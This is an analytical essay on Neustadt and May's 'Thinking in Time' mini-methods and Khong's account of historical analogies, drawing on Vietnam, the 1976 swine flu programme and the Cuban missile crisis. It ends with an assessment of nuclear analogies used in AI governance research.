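# Neustadt and May's "Thinking in Time" method and the use of historical analogies in AI governance

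## What historical analogies do to a decision

*Thinking in Time: The Uses of History for Decision-Makers* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, is about how people in government use the past and how they might use it better. Neustadt, a political scientist, had worked in Harry Truman's White House and advised John F. Kennedy. May was a historian of diplomacy who had argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that American policymakers ordinarily used history badly. The book grew out of a course they taught together at Harvard's Kennedy School of Government, largely to mid-career officials. They offered short exercises, which they called mini-methods, that busy staff could do on paper, and they hoped for improvement at the margin. The historians Brands and Suri note in *Thinking about History and Foreign Policy* that May and Neustadt's books still dominate discussion of the subject decades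 later.

AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and agreements through which people try to steer artificial intelligence, has few precedents of its own. Analysts and officials therefore compare AI to older technologies, mainly nuclear technology, biotechnology and the internet, to make an unfamiliar problem look familiar.

How a historical analogy affects a decision is a separate question from whether the analogy is a good one. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, gives the fullest account of these effects, based on a study of how the United States decided to fight in Vietnam.

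### The inference inside an analogy

Khong defines a historical analogy as an inference that if two events separated in time agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. He writes this as AX:BX::AY:BY, where A is the past event and B is the present one. Both have feature X. The past event also had feature Y, so the reasoner concludes that the present one has it too, or soon will.

His example comes from a White House meeting on 21 July 1965. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers were discussing Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's proposal to add about 100,000 American troops to the 75,000 already committed to South Vietnam. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted to cut American losses instead. Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, disagreed. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, which Johnson's aide Jack Valenti took by hand,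 Lodge thought the threat of a third world war was greater if the United States stayed out, and added: "Similarity to our indolence at Munich." At Munich, in September 1938, Britain and France had agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, and within a year they were at war with him.

Written out in Khong's form, the remark becomes four statements:

- AX: At Munich, the Western powers gave way to an aggressor out of indolence.
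- BX: By staying out of Vietnam, the United States would give way to an aggressor out of indolence.
- AY: A world war followed Munich.
- BY: A world war will follow if the United States stays out of Vietnam.

Historians can check AX and AY against the record, although "indolence" is already a verdict on what happened. BX is a judgment about the present that Ball, for one, did not share. BY lay in the future, so those in the Cabinet Room could only infer it. The psychologists Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, point out that a person can predict this fourth term only by assuming that the two events have the same causal structure. Lodge had to assume that giving way had caused the earlier war and that the same cause would operate in South-East Asia in the 1960s. Valenti's notes contain no argument from Lodge for either assumption.

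### Six tasks and three analogies

Khong's analogical explanation (AE) framework lists six uses of analogies in decision-making. An official can use an analogy to define the situation, assess the stakes and arrive at a prescription. The official can then use the same analogy to evaluate the options by predicting their chances of success, judging whether they are morally right and identifying their dangers.

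The three comparisons that mattered most in 1965 were Munich, Korea and the French war in Indochina. In Korea, the United States went to war in 1950 after the communist North invaded the South, and kept the South from falling. France effectively lost its war in Indochina in 1954, when Vietnamese forces took its stronghold at Dien Bien Phu. The table shows roughly what an official would have drawn from each comparison.

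| Task | Munich, 1938 | Korea, 1950–53 | The French defeat, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the situation | An expansionist power is testing the West | A communist North is attacking its southern neighbour | A Western army faces guerrillas in their own country |
| Assessing the stakes | World peace | The credibility of American commitments, and perhaps world peace | Serious, but lower than the cost of a long war |
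| Prescribing | Do not give way | Send American forces | Cut losses and negotiate |
| Predicting success | Good, if resistance comes early | Good, since South Korea survived | Poor |
| Judging moral rightness | Resisting aggression is right | Defending the victim of an invasion is right | Little guidance; Ball told Johnson that his doubts were not moral ones |
| Warning of dangers | Concessions bring a larger war later | China may enter the war | A protracted war that the public stops supporting |

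A person who accepts the entry in the first row is likely to accept most of the rest of the column. If Vietnam is an invasion by a neighbouring state, the stakes, the remedy and the moral position all look fairly clear. They look quite different if it is a guerrilla war that a European army has already lost. Much of the argument over options therefore takes place while people are describing the problem, though they don't present it as an argument.

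Khong interviewed senior officials and read newly declassified government documents to compare what officials told the public with what they told one another. He deliberately chose a case that favoured people who doubt that analogies influence decisions. Johnson's administration needed public support for the war and often cited Munich and Korea in public, so the natural explanation was that it used the comparisons to persuade. The general policy of containing communism also seemed sufficient to explain the intervention without them. If analogies had influenced the decision even here, it would be harder to doubt their influence in other cases.

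The advisers' preferences did vary with their analogies. Lodge drew on Munich and wanted to fight. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, had run the State Department's Far Eastern bureau when the Korean War began. Korea was his natural model, and he also wanted to fight. Ball, who had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s, wanted to get out. At the July meeting he asked whether the Vietcong, the communist guerrillas in the South, might avoid a direct confrontation, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that they might, but thought that constant harassment would make them fight somewhere.

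Officials used the Korean War to argue more than one side of the Vietnam debate. Ball showed Johnson a chart that related Korean War casualties to public support, and argued that a long war in Vietnam would bring growing pressure to strike directly at the North. When Johnson asked him whether pulling out of Korea would be akin to pulling out of Vietnam, one of the two Bundy brothers in the room (McGeorge was national security adviser, William an assistant secretary of state) broke in, "It is not analogous." He said Korea had a status quo and Vietnam would not. In the State Department notes from that one afternoon, Korea therefore appears as a warning about public opinion, as a test of American commitments and as a comparison that a supporter of the war rejected outright. To understand an official's use of an analogy, one has to know both which past event the official has in mind and which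 lesson the official took from it.

### The form of the intervention

Khong's most distinctive claim is that the Korean analogy shaped how the United States intervened in Vietnam, as well as the fact that it did. In the winter of 1964–65, the administration was deciding whether to continue with occasional air reprisals against North Vietnam, bomb the North quickly and heavily, or begin with limited bombing and increase it step by step. Johnson chose the gradual campaign. Someone who reasoned only from Munich, or only from the doctrine of containment, would have had good reason to act forcefully but no particular reason to act gradually.

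Khong finds the explanation in China's entry into the Korean War. In late 1950, after American-led troops had driven deep into North Korea, China sent its armies against them. Officials who remembered this wanted to save South Vietnam as they had saved South Korea, while keeping every step small enough not to bring China in again. Khong reads the July decision on ground troops the same way. Johnson approved more men but refused McNamara's request to call up reserves, a step that would have looked to Beijing and Moscow like preparation for a much larger war.

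On 21 July, Ball spoke of a great danger that the Chinese would intrude, and Rusk did not expect great casualties "unless the Chinese come in". Neither man mentions 1950 in Valenti's notes of these remarks, so the connection to Korea rests on the wider record that Khong assembled. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) also argues that Korea helps explain both the intervention and the military options that went with it. It adds that options that had seemed to work in Korea failed in Vietnam.

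There are other explanations for the restraint. Johnson had an ambitious domestic programme before Congress and did not want a war emergency to displace it. At the end of the July notes, he asks for the public to be reminded constantly that his administration was doing other things besides bombing, and he names its economic and health projects. A president with no memory of Korea might have refused to call up the reserves for that reason alone. Domestic politics seems to explain the bombing decision less easily, so that decision is better evidence for Khong.

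### Analysis or justification

Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a historian who had served in Kennedy's White House, doubted that analogies do much to shape decisions. He suspected that officials often use history to dignify conclusions they have already reached on other grounds. On this view, Lodge wanted to hold South Vietnam because of his general beliefs about communism and American power, and he cited Munich because it was the most respectable argument he could offer. The analogy would then appear throughout the record without having influenced the decision.

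Brands and Suri observe that policymakers use history to justify a policy they have already settled on as often as they seem to want to learn from it. In their opening example, the 2009 debate over Afghanistan, each side favoured a book about Vietnam that supported its position. White House officials who were sceptical of a larger war read Gordon Goldstein's *Lessons in Disaster*, on the folly of gradual escalation. Pentagon officials preferred Lewis Sorley's *A Better War*, which argued that the American army had learned to fight insurgents in Vietnam and might have salvaged the war if support at home had held.

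Khong replies that officials used the same analogies in secret memoranda and in private meetings like the one in July, where they had no public to persuade. He adds that a need for justification cannot explain why they preferred slow and limited force. Munich can be used to justify almost any forceful policy, so it would have been enough if officials had only wanted a dignified reason to intervene.

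The appeal to privacy is weaker than it looks, because people in closed meetings also try to persuade each other. Lodge, for example, was trying to persuade the president. Khong's point about details is stronger because it provides a test. An analogy that influenced a decision should help explain why people rejected options that their general outlook would have allowed. The two uses can also occur together. An official may lean towards a policy, find an analogy that supports it, and then draw a new prediction or fear from the analogy.

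### Why people pick poor analogies and keep them

Khong thinks that analogies influenced the Vietnam decisions and that officials used them badly, and he uses cognitive psychology to explain why they used them badly. People store past events as patterns, which psychologists call schemas, and fit new information into them. The patterns that come to mind first are recent, vivid or part of a person's own experience. People then judge whether a pattern fits by surface similarities. Korea and Vietnam were both Asian countries with a communist North and an American-backed South, so an official who had dealt with Korea in 1950 would easily recall it when he faced Vietnam.

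In *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), an experiment that Khong draws on, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed that irrelevant details can change what people recommend if they recall a past war. Students read about an imaginary crisis in which a small country faced an aggressive neighbour. For example, some read that refugees were fleeing in boxcars, which recalls the Second World War, and others that they were fleeing in small boats, which recalls Vietnam. Students who read the Second World War details recommended a more interventionist response.

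Despite their surface similarity, Korea and Vietnam differed in ways that mattered to the outcome. The essay in American Diplomacy argues that major communist powers directed the Korean conflict, so Washington's reading of it was largely right, whereas the war in Vietnam had indigenous roots. In Khong's notation, officials were right about AX (that Korea was directed from outside) but wrong about BX (that Vietnam was too).

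In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memorandum disputing the comparison between Vietnam and Korea. He pointed out that in Korea the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, alongside a reasonably stable government and against an army that had crossed the border in force. South Vietnam offered none of these conditions. His colleagues read the memorandum and kept using the analogy. Khong attributes this to a habit that psychologists had already found in the laboratory. People read ambiguous evidence as support for a schema they already hold, and they tend to keep the schema even after their reasons for adopting it have been discredited. A simpler explanation is that Ball's colleagues weighed his objections and found them unconvincing. It is hard to tell from documents which explanation is right, and this is probably the weakest part of Khong's case.

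Other scholars describe the same pattern of choice. The literature review in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, by the political scientists Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), cites May's 1973 conclusion that policymakers rely on the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test its relevance. It also cites Robert Jervis's 1976 finding that decision-makers do not look at a variety of analogies before selecting one. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?*, a commentary from an Australian policy institute, adds that few people who refer to the Munich Agreement know it in fine detail.

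### What analogies do to an audience

To measure whether justification works, Blair and his co-authors ran three survey experiments on a total of 4,444 Americans between April 2023 and June 2024. Respondents read about a foreign crisis in 2030 and what the president had decided to do. Within each scenario, the decision was the same for everyone, and only the president's reason for it varied.

In the first study (1,166 people), the scenario was either a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or a Chinese military base in Panama. Some respondents read that the president compared the invasion with Munich, or the base with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, while a control group read no justification. The scenarios in the second study (1,809 people) were a military intervention to protect the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, which the president likened to the Bosnian War, and a limited strike on Iran's nuclear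 facilities. For Iran, the president cited Vietnam or the Philippine–American War as a reason not to attempt regime change. The third study (1,469 people) returned to Taiwan and added two alternative justifications, the president's gut feeling and the advice of experts from the Defense and State Departments.

On average, an analogy increased by 7.4 percentage points (0.2 points on a five-point scale) the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy. Blair and colleagues also asked about beliefs that might explain the change. Expectations that the policy would succeed rose by 7.8 percentage points, the belief that its benefits outweighed its costs by 5.8, and the sense of a moral obligation to intervene by 4.6. The largest increase, 14.2 points, was in opinions of the president, whom respondents rated higher on qualities such as competence, intelligence and knowledge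 of history, so analogies seem to improve opinions of the speaker more than they increase support for the policy.

The headline figure is less impressive than it looks, because the control group was given no reason for the decision. People were about as confident in the decision when the president cited expert advice as when he cited Munich, and less confident when he cited gut feeling. The Vietnam and Philippine comparisons had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because they gave reasons against regime change but not for the strike the president ordered. These numbers are from the December 2024 version. The journal version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reports the same pattern and adds that the other justifications work through similar mechanisms. The researchers measured how far an analogy persuades the public. They did not test whether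 leaders who reason by analogy choose better or worse policies, so the results bear on Schlesinger's suspicion but hardly at all on Khong's six tasks.

Real speeches have had less effect than invented ones. In *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025) showed people in four countries excerpts from the speeches that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave to each country after Russia's 2022 invasion. Zelensky had chosen analogies to suit each audience: the Second World War for Britain, Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 for the United States, and the Holocaust for Germany and Israel. The excerpts stirred the expected emotions in all four countries but increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little.

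Ghilani and her co-authors came closer to studying what happens in a decision, because they asked people for predictions. In two of their four experiments, some participants read that harshness towards Germany at Versailles in 1919 had led to the Second World War, while others read that appeasement at Munich had. Participants then read an article that described American policy in the nuclear negotiations with Iran as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and predicted what Iran would do next. The researchers expected more pessimistic predictions when the American stance matched the historical mistake participants had read about. Across all four experiments, the effect was in that direction but tiny, at 0.08 of a standard deviation. It was larger, at 0.24, among people whose knowledge of the current situation was well below average. If that holds more widely, analogies should most influence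 people who are making predictions about something they know little about yet.

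## The mini-methods, step by step

Neustadt and May estimate in *Thinking in Time* that serious debate in government begins with the question of what to do at least nine times out of ten. People skip the background and mention the past, if at all, by comparing the situation to an earlier one. The mini-methods postpone deciding what to do until staff have described the situation, checked the comparisons people are making and found out how the problem arose. Later exercises examine the beliefs behind each option and the people and organisations it depends on.

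### Known, Unclear, Presumed

In the first exercise, staff sort whatever people are saying about the situation into three lists, headed Known, Unclear and Presumed. Rick Chersicla, an American army strategist writing in The Field Grade Leader's *Thinking in Time*, points out that military planners already separate facts from assumptions similarly. He quotes Neustadt and May's description of the exercise as "nothing but an injunction to get the facts straight before acting".

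Staff should be able to see from the lists what has changed and why it calls for action, which in turn suggests an aim. If the situation was tolerable earlier, one possible aim is to restore it, as Neustadt and May write in a passage quoted by a reader's summary, Obsidian Rook's *7 Ways You Can Use History Without Fucking Up* (2015). The exercise guards against an error they had often seen, in which officials debated what to do without much thought about why and settled on aims that had little to do with the event that had alarmed them.

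### Likenesses and Differences

When someone offers an analogy, staff write down how the past case resembles the present one and how it differs, before anyone discusses what to do. They should then know which part of the comparison holds and what lesson, if any, it supports.

The exercise guards against the pull of a familiar event. In a passage reproduced in Obsidian Rook's *Alluring Analogs* (2015), Neustadt and May grade analogies by their allure, as irresistible, captivating, merely seductive, or so familiar that people become attached to them without noticing. Jimmy Carter's advisers had an analogy of the last kind when they believed that a new president could get almost anything through Congress in his first hundred days. They were implicitly comparing Carter with earlier presidents whose position in Congress had been stronger.

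Korea was the irresistible case. When the North invaded the South in June 1950, Harry Truman thought of Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931–32, Italy's attack on Ethiopia in 1935 and Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. Each time, an aggressor had taken over a neighbour and the other powers had let it happen. But Korea was one country that the victors of 1945 had divided, and the South Koreans fought, whereas the Austrian army did not. Truman's National Security Council had also judged months earlier that Korea had little strategic value, according to a 1986 review of the book in The New York Review of Books.

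Neustadt and May support Truman's decision to defend the South but argue that he misread the lesson of his analogy. In the 1930s, the League of Nations had failed to repel invaders and restore the previous borders, so the comparison justified doing only that in Korea. Truman then ordered an advance into North Korea, and China entered the war. Neustadt and May suggest that the two lists might have dissuaded him. That is possible, but Republicans were attacking him for "losing" China and he had just won a striking victory, so the lists would have had to outweigh both pressures.

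*A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) reports May's advice that people who could not name at least three likenesses and three differences should discuss the analogy further. The rule checks effort and does not settle whether the analogy is sound. FPRI (2016), an American foreign policy institute, observes that differences between two historical situations almost always outnumber similarities. A simple count would therefore rule out nearly every analogy, so staff have to ask whether a difference affects the lesson.

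### Issue history

Avram Goldberg, who ran the Stop & Shop grocery chain in New England, asked his managers to tell him the story instead of asking them what the problem was. Neustadt and May named this the Goldberg Rule and added two devices to help staff follow it. Staff first draw a time-line from the earliest date that seems significant, then ask a journalist's questions about it: when, where, what, who, how and why. The result is an issue history, from which they can judge which aims are feasible and what achieving them would take. Something that failed before may fail again, though The Field Grade Leader adds that circumstances may have changed enough for it to succeed.

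An issue history also guards against mistaking an old condition for a new event. In July 1979 a senator told Carter of rumours that Soviet combat troops were in Cuba, and satellite photographs confirmed it. Another senator, Frank Church, who was facing a difficult re-election, demanded their withdrawal. During the months of argument that followed, SALT II, the arms control treaty that Carter had just signed, lost support before the Senate could approve it. Officials did not work out until September that the unit had almost certainly been in Cuba since 1962. Kennedy had asked the Soviets to remove their troops that year and had let the matter drop when they balked. As The New York Review of Books recounts, nobody in 1979 had asked when the troops arrived, although Kennedy's secretaries of state and defence were both alive and available.

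### Odds and Alexander's question

Once there are options to compare, staff examine the presumptions behind them. One test is to ask experts for odds. Many experts dislike this, and Neustadt and May suggest a way to handle it, which the journalist Gina Kolata quotes in her book *Flu* (extracted on the blog Thingfinder, 2024). The official tells the expert to imagine standing beside him at a press briefing, then asks whether the official would be right to say the odds are X. If the expert says no, the official tries Y, and so on. When two experts give different numbers, the official can ask why.

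This exposes disagreements that a shared recommendation would hide. Suppose one doctor expects a mild epidemic and another thinks an epidemic is unlikely but could be severe. Both can vote for mass vaccination without discovering that they disagree about how likely an epidemic is and how severe it might be.

In the second test, Alexander's question, the group asks what new information would change its mind. A good answer includes observations that people could make and what the group would do differently in response. Without such an answer, officials who revisit the decision months later have no agreed grounds for changing it.

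### Placement, and time as a stream

Officials also make presumptions about other people. Placement improves on these by setting public events and the known details of a person's past on one time-line, to estimate how that person sees an issue. Frances Perkins, Franklin Roosevelt's Secretary of Labor, did not get on with Mary Anderson, who directed the Women's Bureau in Perkins's department, although they might look like natural allies. Their class backgrounds, upper for Perkins and lower for Anderson, help to explain why. Staff can place an organisation in the same way. The CIA's history, for instance, is of several separate groups that became one agency largely in name. Neustadt and May admit that placement is a refined kind of stereotyping, according to Obsidian Rook. It gives staff a better first guess, which they revise when the person turns out to be different.

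Seeing time as a stream is more a habit of mind than an exercise. Honest History's short notice of the book, *Thinking in Time*, describes the habit as treating the past as a guide to the future, noticing where the present departs from the past, and continuously comparing past, present and future. Neustadt and May's model is George Marshall, secretary of state in the late 1940s. A general who had commanded in China urged him to send several thousand troops to help Chiang Kai-shek against the communists, but Marshall would send only money and supplies. He had watched Americans grow disillusioned with the conquest of the Philippines and the First World War after their early enthusiasm, and he expected the public to tire of a war in China too.

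### Swine flu, 1976

Alexander's question comes from a decision Neustadt had already studied for the government. In late January 1976 an outbreak of respiratory disease began among recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, and an apparently healthy nineteen-year-old died. On 12 February the influenza laboratory of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) told its director, David Sencer, that some patients had a type of swine flu virus that had not circulated for more than fifty years. According to a draft official review, *Lessons Learned from 1976 Swine Influenza Program*, scientists then believed that a new strain inevitably brought a pandemic. This strain was also related to the virus they blamed for the pandemic of 1918–19, which had killed about 450,000 Americans.

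Joseph Califano, who became Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare the following year, asked Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to find out what had happened next. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs the decision largely from interviews. Its chapter *Sencer Decides* describes the 10 March meeting where Sencer put the problem to his advisory committee on immunisation. Reuel Stallones, a dean of public health, summed up the consensus that there was a new strain that passed between people, that new strains had always led to pandemics, and that for the first time doctors had both the knowledge and the time to immunise everyone. "If we believe in preventive medicine," he concluded, "we have no choice."

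Neustadt and May's lists did not yet exist at the time of the meeting, but the 1978 report contains enough evidence to fill them in. In the table, "Authors" marks a point that Neustadt and Fineberg make in much the same terms, and "Reconstructed" marks an entry inferred from the facts and quotations they give.

| List | Entry for March 1976 | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The virus has passed from person to person at Fort Dix | Reconstructed |
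| Known | Six weeks later, nobody has found it spreading anywhere else | Reconstructed |
| Unclear | Whether it has died out in humans or is spreading unseen | Authors |
| Unclear | How severe an epidemic would be | Authors |
| Unclear | Whether army recruits are unusually susceptible | Reconstructed |
| Presumed | A new strain always brings a pandemic | Reconstructed |
| Presumed | Severe epidemics recur about every ten years | Reconstructed |
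| Presumed | One dose per person will be enough | Authors |
| Presumed | The public will accept the vaccine and publicity will be favourable | Authors |
| Presumed | A stockpile would be useless | Authors |
| Likeness to 1918 | The viruses are related | Authors |
| Likeness to 1918 | Young adults are at risk | Authors |
| Likeness to 1918 | The virus passes between people | Reconstructed |
| Difference from 1918 | Antibiotics would hold down the death rate | Authors |
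| Difference from 1918 | Manufacturers can make a vaccine before the next flu season | Authors |
| Difference from 1918 | The 1918 virus was sweeping the world; this one has appeared in one camp | Reconstructed |

The most instructive entry is the ten-year cycle, which Sencer listed under "Facts" in the memorandum he wrote after the meeting and which later evidence overturned. The likenesses show that a serious pandemic was possible, but they are very little help in estimating how probable it was. To judge the probability, the committee relied on the rule about new strains, which was based on only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Doctors had also documented two human infections with swine flu, in 1974 and 1975, that did not spread beyond the patients' families. These cases were weaker evidence because both patients had been in close contact with pigs and the Fort Dix recruits had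 not, but they belonged in the discussion.

Nobody at the meeting gave odds. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading virologist, thought a pandemic very likely. Most of the others seem to have privately put the chance at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they told Neustadt and Fineberg this only after no pandemic had come, and hindsight may have lowered the figures. Low odds would not have ruled out the programme. A 2 per cent chance of losing 450,000 people is an expected loss of 9,000 lives, and many governments would pay heavily to avoid that. But the committee did not expect a pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, and even at 20 per cent the most likely outcome by far was no pandemic. Stating the odds would have made members think about what mass vaccination would do to the country if no pandemic came.

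Russell Alexander, a professor of public health at the University of Washington, believed that doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million bodies. A *New York Times* reporter who attended the meeting remembered him asking at what point in the progress of the disease and the preparations the government should stop preparing to immunise everybody and stockpile the vaccine instead. He got no answer. Alexander was a mild man whom colleagues found easy to discount, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not draw him out.

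Sencer and his staff had discussed stockpiling the day before and dismissed it, because a vaccinated person needed two weeks to develop immunity, while influenza took only a few days to make people ill and could travel by air. Neustadt and Fineberg answer, in their chapter *Reflections*, that only the decision to manufacture was urgent. The government could have ordered the vaccine at once and begun injections after an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them that the states could have planned and vaccinated within two months of swine flu reappearing. That estimate came from critics after the event, and two months is a long time in an influenza epidemic, so the case for stockpiling remains arguable, but the case for discussing it on 10 March is much stronger.

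Sencer instead combined manufacture and vaccination in a single "go or no go" decision with a two-week deadline. In his memorandum, he proposed immunising 213 million people in three months at a cost of $134 million, including $100 million for vaccine. He included three other options, framed so that a reader would reject them. President Gerald Ford accepted the proposal and announced a national programme. By the summer there was still no sign of the disease, but Ford had no grounds for reconsidering, because his advisers kept telling him that a pandemic was possible and its probability unknown.

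More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December after investigators linked the vaccine with Guillain-Barré syndrome, which Califano's introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg describes as often paralysing and sometimes fatal. Stallones explained the committee's logic to Neustadt and Fineberg as a four-cell table: pandemic or no pandemic, programme or no programme. He thought public health suffered avoidable harm in only one cell, a pandemic without a programme. The country ended up with a programme and no pandemic, an outcome he had counted as harmless.

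### The missile crisis as a success

Neustadt and May open their book with a decision they admire. On 16 October 1962 Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. His first meeting followed the usual pattern and ended with his saying that the United States would certainly "take out these missiles". Over the next six days, unusually, his advisers argued about their analogies. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, said that a surprise air strike would be Pearl Harbor in reverse. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, called the comparison silly and listed the differences, including that the missiles were ninety miles from Florida and that Washington had been warning foreign powers out of the hemisphere since the Monroe Doctrine. But the similarity that remained, that America would be launching a sneak attack, won the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon,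 over to Robert Kennedy's side. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviets withdrew the missiles. Neustadt and May suspect that the American debate influenced the outcome but concede that Moscow's decisions may have been the only ones that mattered.

### How good the evidence is

The case for the mini-methods rests mainly on stories like these, which Neustadt and May chose. They call the missile crisis a success because the participants and most journalists did. Kennedy's advisers had no mini-methods to follow, so their success suggests that questioning an analogy is worthwhile but doesn't show that staff who fill in lists will question it as well as they did. Neustadt and May took Alexander's question from the swine flu decision and then used the same decision to show the question's value, so that case illustrates the exercise but doesn't test it.

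Neustadt and May also knew how each story had ended, which makes it much easier to pick out the presumptions that failed. Their general defence is that they claim little. They promise marginal improvements and protection against common mistakes, and they insist that the exercises are no substitute for judgment. Neustadt and Fineberg similarly admit that some of their advice depends on "the hopeful light of hindsight". These replies are reasonable, but they make the method hard to refute, because a bad decision by people who used the lists would show only that lists are not enough.

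Political scientists wanted the method to be more systematic. Margaret Jane Wyszomirski complained in 1987 that the book does not compare its cases systematically or explicitly, which in her view reduces its explanatory power for scholars. *Book Review of Thinking Time* (Garzon, 2023) notes that she softened the criticism because Neustadt and May were writing for officials. Alexander George's objection is harder to answer this way because it concerns something officials need. In *Knowledge for Statecraft* (1999), he argues that Neustadt and May warn against relying on a single analogy but do not explain how to draw a correct lesson from many cases. George's own method was to ask the same questions about every instance of a problem, such as attempts at deterrence, and work out the conditions in which a strategy tends to succeed. That takes years of research, whereas the mini-methods are meant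 for people who have only an afternoon.

Officials can also use the lists to win an argument. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy sent Lyndon Johnson a nine-page comparison of the American and French positions in Vietnam and found almost nothing but differences. He had chosen France in 1954, when it was on the verge of defeat. Neustadt and May point out that France in 1950 or 1951, before its heaviest losses, would have been a fairer match. The two lists don't prevent this, because the person who fills them in also picks the date.

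The other evidence comes from surveys of former students. Obsidian Rook reports that officials who had taken the Harvard course rated the placement of organisations as the most useful of the exercises. These officials had chosen the course and were judging its usefulness themselves, so their answers are better evidence of what they liked than of whether their decisions improved.

There seems to be no published controlled test of the exercises, although one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give several dozen teams of officials the same file on an unfamiliar crisis and ask half the teams to complete the lists before discussing options. Judges who did not know which teams had completed the lists could count the unsupported assumptions in each recommendation. The researchers could then release new information that undermined the original analogy and see which teams changed their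 minds.

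## Testing the nuclear analogy

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz (2025) reviewed work that compares AI with nuclear technology. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked their reference lists for more. She kept 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on the nuclear past. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without looking closely at a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Her sample therefore leans towards researchers who thought the comparison was worth making.

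Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Their authors tend to justify the comparison with the same similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter to the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. The same differences also recur across the works. AI is software, private companies build most of it, it changes very fast, outsiders find it hard to monitor, and governments do not agree about its dangers.

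Many of these authors already list likenesses and differences, but they seem to have adopted the practice independently. Hatz's reference list contains nothing by Neustadt, May or Khong. One of the 43 works may cite them, but the methods she describes are different: detailed histories of a nuclear case, structured comparisons of several industries, and looser uses of the nuclear past to support a proposal. In her account, authors use the likenesses to justify a comparison and the differences to qualify it, whereas Neustadt and May wanted both lists written before any proposal.

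### Several analogies under one name

Hatz points out that "the nuclear analogy" covers many different comparisons. Some writers liken today's AI laboratories to the physicists of 1938–45, who knew that a bomb was possible in theory before anyone had built one. Others mean the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises the treaty as a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament and share peaceful technology. A third group looks at nuclear power stations and wants AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

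An objection to one of these comparisons may hardly affect another. No AI disaster has occurred on the scale of Hiroshima, which seriously weakens the argument that a treaty will come soon. It weakens the argument for a safety regulator much less, because governments regulate many industries that have never caused a disaster of that size.

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) examines the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Hatz, Ord concludes from the success of Soviet spies that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, key ideas would leak and rivals would stay too close behind for the leader to pause.

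The nuclear analogy is weak on how long a lead lasts. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* holds that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the Soviet Union could have built one within a few years anyway. It also blames the poor security partly on wartime conditions, since the project could not be choosy about talent and several agencies shared the work of catching spies. Even with the leaks, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. The history is good evidence that ideas leak, but very little evidence of how long an AI developer's lead would last or how much time safety work would need.

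Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) examined the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz reports two lessons from their study, that a shocking new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable and that support for them can then fade. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the plan's failure to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2025) put more weight on Soviet suspicion that the plan would cement American dominance, and warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. A single failure with at least five possible causes can support almost any of these lessons. Zaidi and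 Dafoe acknowledge the problem of relying on one case.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) adapt mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that neither superpower would attack because the other could destroy it in return. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state does not try to dominate the world with superintelligent AI because it knows rivals could sabotage its data centres. Hatz also describes work by Seth Baum and colleagues (2022) that starts from deterrence but reaches almost the opposite arrangement, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure.

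Sabotage also depends on noticing the rival's project in time. Nobody could miss a nuclear attack, but the most advanced AI models can exist for months while outsiders know little about them. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on charts that Anthropic published in December, describes three unreleased models dating from August, September and November. The two later ones scored higher on the company's own capabilities index than anything it had released.

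### "AI needs an IAEA"

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), academics, states and leaders including the UN secretary-general also proposed an IAEA for AI that year. The underlying inference is that inspectors could help to contain AI because they helped to contain nuclear technology, which is also dangerous and has peaceful uses.

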